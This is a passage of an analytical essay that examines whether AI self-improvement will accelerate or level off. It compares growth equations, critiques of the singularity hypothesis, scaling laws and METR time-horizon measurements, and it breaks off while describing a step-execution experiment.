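# Diminishing returns and the limits of trend extrapolation in forecasts of AI progress

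## The two claims and the shapes that growth can take

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helps write the code for new models, and runs experiments to improve them. Some researchers expect the improved systems to speed up this work further. I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the term now roughly means an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Critics reply that improvement gets harder as it goes on, or that the forecasts only extrapolate past trends. Many make both claims, but the two need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

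The levelling-off claim is about the world: each improvement to AI takes more effort than the one before, so AI capability will flatten before it runs away. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog essay from the GPT-4 period, argues that researchers pick the easiest improvements first, each later change takes more work and achieves less, and a curve that rose steeply at first flattens into an S. The essay suggests several possible causes, including computing hardware, training data and some limit on how complex an intelligence can become. It is cautious and accepts that a period of faster progress is possible.

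The evidence claim is that a curve can fit the past very well and still fail to predict next year. It applies, for example, to a projection in a recent paper. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects systems "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The objection is much older than GPT-4. An essay on Stanford's computer science site, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, raises it against Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extended an exponential trend in technology through the twenty-first century. The essay cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected cases of growth that looked exponential and turned out to be S-shaped. It then looks for reasons why AI has a theoretical ceiling, a level it cannot pass however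 much effort goes in. This is the levelling-off claim, and Modis's cases don't establish it for AI. They show that exponential growth can end, but not whether growth in AI will end soon, end late or speed up first.

The evidence claim also counts against sceptics, because if past data cannot show that growth will continue, a curve fitted to those data cannot show that it will level off. A recent example uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. The research organisation introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data. They put its inflection point, where growth per period stops rising and starts falling, at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper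 appeared. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a plateau. Their second, more elaborate model gives much the same projections as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so they could hardly distinguish the two with the measurements they had.

Their argument rests on a theory about the causes. They treat capability as the product of a model's basic skill and its trained ability to reason, give each its own S-curve, and conclude that growth ends unless another breakthrough arrives. They leave the question of whether one will arrive to others, since it is a question about AI research. A levelling-off claim can rest on a mechanism like this and still hold if the evidence claim is true, but the mechanism then needs its own support.

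### Four growth equations

Let x be some measure of AI capability and dx/dt the rate at which it changes. In the simplest models of self-improvement, that rate depends only on x, because a system's capability affects how much it contributes to the next round of improvement. In the equations below, k sets the speed of growth, a is a small positive number and K is a ceiling on x.

- Slowing growth without a ceiling: dx/dt = kx^(1−a). The measure rises for ever, by a smaller percentage each period. Starting from 1, it follows x = (1 + akt)^(1/a).
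- Exponential growth: dx/dt = kx. The percentage stays the same, and so does the doubling time: x = e^(kt).
- Hyperbolic growth: dx/dt = kx^(1+a). The percentage rises with the level reached, and x = (1 − akt)^(−1/a) goes to infinity at a finite date, t = 1/(ak).
- Logistic growth: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K). While x is tiny beside K, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is almost exponential. At half the ceiling it passes its inflection point, and then it flattens: x = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt)).

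Ord presents the logistic as an exponential minus a damping term, kx²/K, which starts out too small to notice and ends up in charge.

All four curves in the table start at 1, with a = 0.05, K = 1,000, and k chosen so that the exponential doubles once per period.

| Period | Slowing, no ceiling | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
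| 2 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 43.7 | 64.0 | 106 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 384 | 1,024 | 4,967 | 506 |
| 20 | 37,500 | 1.05 million | 18 billion | 999 |
| 30 | 1.55 million | 1.07 billion | infinite at period 28.9 | just under 1,000 |

After two periods the highest value is only about 10% above the lowest, and few measures of AI are precise enough to detect a gap of that size. By period 20 the curves are far apart. At period 10 the logistic curve, which is halfway to its ceiling, is still above the slowing curve, which has no ceiling. An observer who compared the two levels at that point might well guess wrong about which process was approaching a limit.

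The infinity in a hyperbolic model need not be taken literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and he reads such a model as describing one stretch of the curve, before something unmodelled takes over. He also shows that the four equations omit some kinds of growth. If dx/dt = x log x, growth overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would therefore be acceleration, but not by itself evidence of a hyperbola.

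In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach the same dividing line using economics. They hold outside inputs such as human researchers and chips fixed, and ask how much the pace of improvement rises when the level of AI technology rises by 1%. If the pace rises by more than 1%, the result is self-sustaining acceleration. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by less, growth is slower than exponential. They call this last case "fizzling out", though it includes the slowing column above, which passes a million before period 30. Which case applies to AI depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times AI methods double in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that acceleration at one moment does not imply acceleration for ever.

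### What the forecasts measure

The x in these equations can stand for several quantities, and they behave differently. The most familiar is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model it as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how steeply scores climb, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far from that point the test stops registering differences. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the more capable, and OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older and far easier test. So a benchmark score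 always flattens in the end, whatever capability is doing.

METR introduced the time horizon to get around that limit. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks against the clock, then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of the model's success against human time and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For o3, that length was about 110 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long o3 can work unattended; AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that o3 can do any two-hour office job, since the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

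Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models can still be compared after individual benchmarks have saturated. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 170 would be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. If "5000 times more capable" refers to time horizon, the same progress comes to about 60 ECI points, which sounds much less dramatic. Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating and exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

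Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how little of it a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2's error at predicting text took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer who uses ten times the compute with methods 700 times as efficient has 7,000 times the effective compute.

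Both numbers are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. A factor of 700 over seven years averages about 2.5 a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Multiplying the two factors also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, and they may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gain for 2017–2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses. These are the move to the transformer design behind today's language models and a better balance between model size and training data. On that account, part of the apparent progress in methods came from spending more on compute.

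### Four outcomes that critics run together

A person who doubts runaway AI progress may expect growth not to accelerate, to slow, to stop at a ceiling, or to stop only at a ceiling far above human level. People often cite evidence for one of these views as support for another.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In December 2024 o1 scored 142.7, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. A critic can correctly cite this line as showing no acceleration, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to five ECI points, the line would also mean that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

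Slowing growth is weak evidence that growth will stop. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses the usual example of diminishing returns, microchips, where the research spending needed to sustain Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) has risen drastically. Yet chips kept improving for decades as that spending rose. Ord points out that in the standard economic models, where returns diminish as a power law, diminishing returns alone cannot halt growth.

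Real ceilings exist, and some are low. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency. But kernels are only one component, and other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. We can therefore infer little about the ceiling on the whole system from the ceiling on kernels, just as we can infer little about the limit of models from a benchmark they have saturated.

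The height of a ceiling matters more than its existence. Ord lists several ceilings that might apply, from the available training data and the best possible neural network to the energy of a single star, and some of these may lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point. With K at a million instead of a thousand, the logistic column in the table would read 1,023 at period 10, against 1,024 for the exponential. The sceptical blog essay describes a similar possibility, in which progress stalls at a "merely" somewhat superhuman level and the consequences are still profound. Ord sketches a path on which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a much faster exponential and only later levels off. On such a path, years of progress could fit into months long before the ceiling noticeably slowed growth. An argument from ceilings therefore counts against an intelligence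 explosion only if it gives a reason to place the ceiling fairly close to AI's current level.

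## The argument that self-improvement must slow down

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But an explosion is not certain, because each new machine may be a smaller improvement than the last or take longer to design.

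In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step with the premise that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent ...". David Thorstad quotes and attacks this key premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If it holds, a system 10% more intelligent than the people who built it is also 10% better at design. If each system improves on its designer by the same 10%, intelligence grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. Chalmers expected even faster growth, because he thought a 10% gain would probably bring breakthroughs and make the next gain significantly larger.

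The speed of self-improvement in calendar time depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds, for rewriting the software wrapped around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to the lithography machines that print chips. Thorstad makes a similar point with growth rates. Intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two years.

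Chalmers's evidence is a single comparison. Alan Turing's design ability, he suggests, was only a little above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this samples one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and much less capable of designing such a machine. These objections are fair, and they leave the word "always" without support. But a weak defence of a premise doesn't make the premise false, and for that the sceptics need an argument of their own. Put together from several writers, it runs like this:

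1. Improvements to AI get harder to find as AI gets better.
2. A better AI system is better at finding them, but not by enough to make up for the added difficulty.
3. More chips, more copies of the system and faster work do not make up the difference either, because some part of the process holds back the rest.
4. The slowdown sets in before AI is far above human level.

Therefore there will be no intelligence explosion.

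Both sides overstate how much of this logic alone can settle. If ability lags behind difficulty at every level, and nothing else makes up the difference, then growth must be slower than exponential. Rising difficulty alone implies nothing about the shape of growth, because the systems working on the problems also improve. Whether ability does lag behind, by how much and from what level are empirical questions about AI research. Ord shows that even good measurements of returns over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes an equation for the rest of the curve, since strong growth later can make up for weak growth now.

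### Whether improvements get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and the wait between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks. His examples come from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty US-approved drugs; by the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. In semiconductors, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

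In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument about the study of the mind, which they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), they argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They were disputing Ray Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software has to come from a detailed science of the brain, from duplicating brains or from building an equivalent from scratch. They did not expect the science to be ready by 2045 without a massive acceleration.

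Developers arrived at language models by something closer to the third route. They worked without a detailed theory of the brain, so the slow pace of neuroscience did not hold them back. The same kind of difficulty could still slow AI research itself. Walsh allows that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to improve further may get harder even faster.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, gave another reason in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), this one about human researchers. As knowledge grows, their education takes longer and their fields get narrower. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for MIRI, the research institute he founded. He pointed out that every human has to start learning from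 scratch, whereas a program's knowledge can be copied to another program.

Thorstad grants that artificial researchers would cope better than humans with a large stock of knowledge. He thinks the main difficulty is that the easy problems get solved first, whoever does the research. That seems right, and many people who expect explosive growth agree. He cites two of their models that already include falling research productivity. They dispute only whether the remaining problems get harder faster than researchers get better at solving them.

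### Whether ability keeps up with difficulty

Ed Felten put a sceptical answer as an equation, on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. For more than thirty years the hardware and the algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, rose in a straight line. Suppose that designing machines is like chess, so that design ability rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Then

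dI/dt = k log I,

and by time T intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. With natural logarithms and k = 1, it takes 24 units of time to climb from 10 to 100, another 147 to reach 1,000 and another 1,069 to reach 10,000. There is no ceiling, but each tenfold gain takes six or seven times as long as the one before.

Felten finds it very plausible that machine design behaves like this, though he says nobody can know for sure. He bases his view on computational complexity theory, which studies how much more one can achieve with more computation. The essayist Gwern answers such arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The theorems typically concern exact answers in the worst case, which engineers rarely need. Finding the shortest tour of a large set of cities is intractable in the worst case, yet by 2007 solvers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within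 0.0474% of the optimum. The theorems also leave out constant factors, so two systems can face the same steep rise in difficulty while one runs orders of magnitude faster. Complexity theory therefore doesn't prove that AI design must slow down. Felten's equation could still be correct, since design might have logarithmic returns for some other reason.

As evidence, Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

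The argument depends on the units of measurement, as in Ord's chess example, and Walsh, though a sceptic, concedes this for intelligence in general. Chalmers's premise has the same weakness, because a gain can be proportionate on one scale but not on another. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible metric that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, which came later, is one, but the same objection about units applies to it.

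No choice of units changes how much research a system gets done in a week, though, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a formula that brings this out. In Thorstad's summary, it reads:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the system's own effort rises in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays constant, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. Bostrom argues for faster growth. He supposes that roughly constant human effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law plus better software, which requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/I. Once the system supplies the effort itself, the growth rate is proportional to I², and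 growth is hyperbolic. On Bostrom's numbers, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad replies that hardware capacity isn't intelligence, and that the effort behind Moore's law wasn't constant, since doublings came to need about eighteen times as much research. The second objection weakens the argument less than he claims. At a doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three million times between 1971 and 2014. If effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, the effort per added transistor still fell, roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. A system that supplied effort in proportion to I would then grow at a rate of about I^1.8, which is still hyperbolic.

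The argument therefore depends on the other correction, that a machine with three million times as many transistors does not do three million times as much research. This is plainly true of bare hardware. For AI systems that do research, we need to measure how much more research the extra transistors yield, and economists have tried to weigh this against the rising difficulty of research when estimating r.

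Bostrom also suggests five ways recalcitrance might be low. Engineers might simplify the first emulation of a human brain so that it ran faster, or a system might absorb the whole Library of Congress, or run on better hardware. A single software insight might be the last missing piece, or a system might become good enough at general reasoning to work on its own improvement. Thorstad finds the first three plausible as improvements but sees no reason why they should continue for long. In his view, the other two only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen. This is a reasonable criticism of Bostrom's list as evidence, but it isn't an estimate of how recalcitrance will behave.

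Walsh doubts that intelligence easily turns into design ability. He argues that people who expect a singularity confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech and objects, but that these gains had not improved deep learning itself, and people had made every improvement to the algorithms. Humans also find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century. Thinking faster doesn't remove the difficulty, since a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. His distinction holds, but his evidence from deep learning is out of date because AI systems now do part of the work on their successors.

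Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew for several million years, and natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains unless the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. In a 2013 paper, he infers that the marginal returns to brain size increased over that period, and he repeats this conclusion in his MIRI reply. The returns presumably increased because the brain's "software" was improving as well.

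Gwern, who also argues against the sceptics, interprets the animal evidence differently. A cat has 760 million neurons, nearly eleven times as many as a mouse, but does not seem eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, and each addition surely brought less than the one before. The two interpretations are compatible, because Yudkowsky is measuring the benefit to survival and Gwern is measuring visible ability. Together they suggest that small gains in ability can have very large effects. They don't support Chalmers's premise, because our ancestors did not design the brains of their successors.

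### Whether anything else makes up the difference

Even if a system's greater intelligence is not enough to sustain further improvement, the system might still add computers. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. (Doubling a designer's ability multiplies the intelligence it can design by √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.) Gwern answers that the machine could reach 100% by copying itself. Naam's calculation makes sense only as a claim that each unit of computation yields a smaller gain than the last, and in that case the machine can use more units, as people already do when they build supercomputers.

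Copies of an AI system may help less than their number suggests. Yudkowsky recalls a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who, led by four chess masters, coordinated their moves in an online forum. He concludes that one good mind can outdo a thousand ordinary ones, because speech is a slow way to join brains together. A sceptic could use the same game to argue that if AI systems also coordinate badly, a million copies may add little to what a few can do.

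Some parts of the work may also be hard to speed up. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects the parts that cannot speed up to include mining, building factories and generating power, and he adds that the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Chollet went further and predicted that other parts of any self-improving system will inevitably become bottlenecks, and that opposing processes will arise to "squash" the improvement. He argues that such systems never achieve exponential progress in practice, and that science has advanced linearly.

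Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people found ways around one shortage after another. This disproves Chollet's claim as he stated it, but steady economic growth isn't an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about science's recent record, which he blames on bureaucracy without offering evidence. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet had added that scientific progress stayed linear even though the number of scientists and engineers rose exponentially. If he is right, an AI system would have to multiply the research effort again and again just to keep progress steady.

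Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can run no new physical experiments, only programs on their computers. He guesses that progress would speed up by a factor of perhaps 50. If the computers were a thousand times faster instead and the researchers were unchanged, he thinks progress would speed up by a factor of 5 at most. These are guesses, but they show that an advocate of the intelligence explosion can accept that bottlenecks would greatly reduce the speedup.

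Ord notes that if AI merely ran the same research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, without changing the shape of the curve. A bottleneck that allows a tenfold speed-up would not prevent an explosion of that kind. If half the work stayed at human speed, research could go at most twice as fast, and if one hundredth did, at most a hundred times as fast. Bottlenecks almost certainly exist, but their effect depends on how much of the work stays at human speed, and neither Thorstad nor Chollet estimates this for AI research.

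### How far above human level the slowdown begins

Walsh uses a simple example to show how a system could improve itself forever yet make little progress. The system starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. Each gain is half the previous one, so the system never gets past 2. This result depends on the numbers chosen. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink at every step, but they eventually take the system past any level, although reaching 10 takes over 12,000 steps. And if the first step in Walsh's series took the system from 1 to 11, the same halving would bring it close to 21.

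Walsh is right that physical laws impose limits, and some problems are beyond any computer. He accepts that human intelligence need not be near such limits, but sees little reason to think they lie far beyond it. He also asks why runaway growth should begin at human level, since humans occupy one small region of a scale that runs up from the cockroach. This is a fair challenge to Good's version of the argument, but it matters less if AI speeds up research gradually by taking over one part of the work after another.

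Chollet argues that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and gain exceptional power, but they do not. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what a different design could do. Similarly, we can't learn whether humans can reach the Moon from the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket. Chollet also points out that no problem-solver beats chance across all possible problems. This is true but has little bearing here, because most possible problems have no pattern, while real-world problems usually do.

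Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude, or, in Chalmers's comparison, by as much as the most intelligent human exceeds a mouse. He says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Over that much growth, even a mild decline in research productivity compounds until it slows progress substantially. He allows that such a decline may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

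*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, addresses this difference by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and faces much less compelling objections. It also defends the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. The argument about the weak version is a good answer to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, because a tenfold speed-up would compress years of AI progress into months without requiring growth over many orders of magnitude.

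### Computer chess as a test

Chess is the sceptics' favourite example of diminishing returns, yet machines ended up far above the best humans. Felten reports that ratings rise in a straight line while hardware and algorithms improve exponentially. If so, each further 100 points requires those inputs to grow by about the same factor again. A 100-point lead is a modest advantage, with the stronger player expected to score 64%.

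Magnus Carlsen, who may be the strongest human player in history, peaked at a rating of about 2882. In 2016 the leading program, Komodo, was rated 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of about 94%. Treating that score as the chance of winning each game, which ignores draws, Gwern calculates that Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Programs passed the whole human range despite steeply diminishing returns, because that range is narrow and their ratings kept rising linearly.

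The returns here may not be diminishing, since that depends on whether one measures in Elo points or in odds of winning. A difference of 120 Elo points doubles the odds. If each doubling of computing power added 120 points, the rating would show diminishing returns, but the odds would grow in proportion to computing power. The choice of scale does not affect Carlsen's chances against Komodo.

Chollet also argues that no single AI could build its own successor, because it takes a whole civilisation to build an intelligence greater than a human's. Yudkowsky uses board games to argue against this. As a general rule about what one system can do, it failed when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. It failed more dramatically in Go, where human players had built up their knowledge over generations and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, with no human games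 to learn from. But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can find out at once whether a change has helped, whereas much research offers no such signal.

Chess therefore refutes one step in the sceptical argument, the inference that diminishing returns imply a limit near human level. It is not evidence that improvement can sustain itself, because the exponential growth in hardware and algorithms came from chip makers and programmers, and without them the ratings would have risen far more slowly. Komodo's rating did not affect how fast people could build the next chess program, whereas an AI system that does AI research does affect how fast people can build its successor. Whether that effect outpaces the growing difficulty of the work is an open question.

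## What more training compute buys

Researchers have measured compute better than any other input to AI progress, and diminishing returns are clearest there. Scaling laws are equations fitted to the errors of many models trained with different amounts of compute. According to these equations, more compute reliably reduces error, but each further reduction requires far more compute than the last. How much this matters depends on how useful a small reduction in error is and how long developers can keep multiplying their compute.

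### How error falls with compute

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its error at this task, the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and fitted

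L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With this exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

The millionfold figure applies to the whole loss, which no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The equation has no floor, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and included a floor in their equation:

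L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. Only the other two terms, which make up the reducible error, shrink as compute grows. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so if a developer divides it well between model size and data, the reducible error falls as C^−0.154. Halving that error takes about 90 times as much compute, and cutting it to a quarter takes over 8,000 times as much, which are large increases but far less than a millionfold.

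The exponents are approximate. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data and challenged their reported confidence intervals. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), warns that slopes differ between experimental settings and recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model.

One extrapolation from these laws failed. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. By then developers had trained very large models on fairly little text. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size,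 on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less text look worse than it had to, and because many of their models were very small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the error to the use of early results from unfinished training runs. The lines fitted well over many orders of magnitude, but the advice drawn from them was wrong at the next scale up.

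The same two models show that loss is a poor guide to ability. The fitted equation gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and about 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

### The same gains in ECI points

The returns to extra compute look better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues found that, across models, the ECI score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Fifteen points is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gain per tenfold increase has stayed roughly constant over many orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues built the scores behind the index without using compute data, so their method did not guarantee this result.

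A score that rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute still shows diminishing returns. A developer who goes from one unit of compute to ten gains 15 points from nine more units. The next 15 points require ninety more units, and the 15 after that require nine hundred.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which at this slope adds 9 to 10.5 ECI points a year. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which would add another 7. The total is slightly more than the 14 points a year that the index has gained, and the match is rough because outsiders have little reliable data on the training compute of models released since 2024. On these figures, more than half of the progress came from using more compute.

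The slope may overstate what compute does by itself. Each five-point rise in ECI has accompanied roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so by that slope, ten times the compute should lengthen the time horizon about eightfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found a much smaller effect when it compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same training methods, and ten times the compute lengthened their time horizon less than threefold, or about 7.5 ECI points. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so in a comparison across all models, some of the gains that appear to come from compute may come from better methods.

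### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The model completes t steps with probability p^t. The length it completes half the time is therefore

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
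| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, raising a model's per-step accuracy from 90% to 99%, a gain of nine percentage points, adds about 62 steps to the length of task it can complete half the time. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% adds over 6,000 steps, but that gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point and would hardly show on a test made of single steps.

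*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. It points out that METR's time horizon could double at regular intervals while gains in step accuracy shrank. A model whose horizon starts at one step and doubles five times would need step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

At high accuracy, doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete still requires halving its error rate at each step. If that rate fell as slowly as the reducible error in Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, each doubling would take about 90 times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues' within-family estimate is lower, at 4.6 times. On either figure, the time horizon can grow exponentially over time only if compute, or the efficiency with which developers use it, also grows exponentially.

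Sinha and colleagues then tested how far models can carry out a plan supplied to them. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

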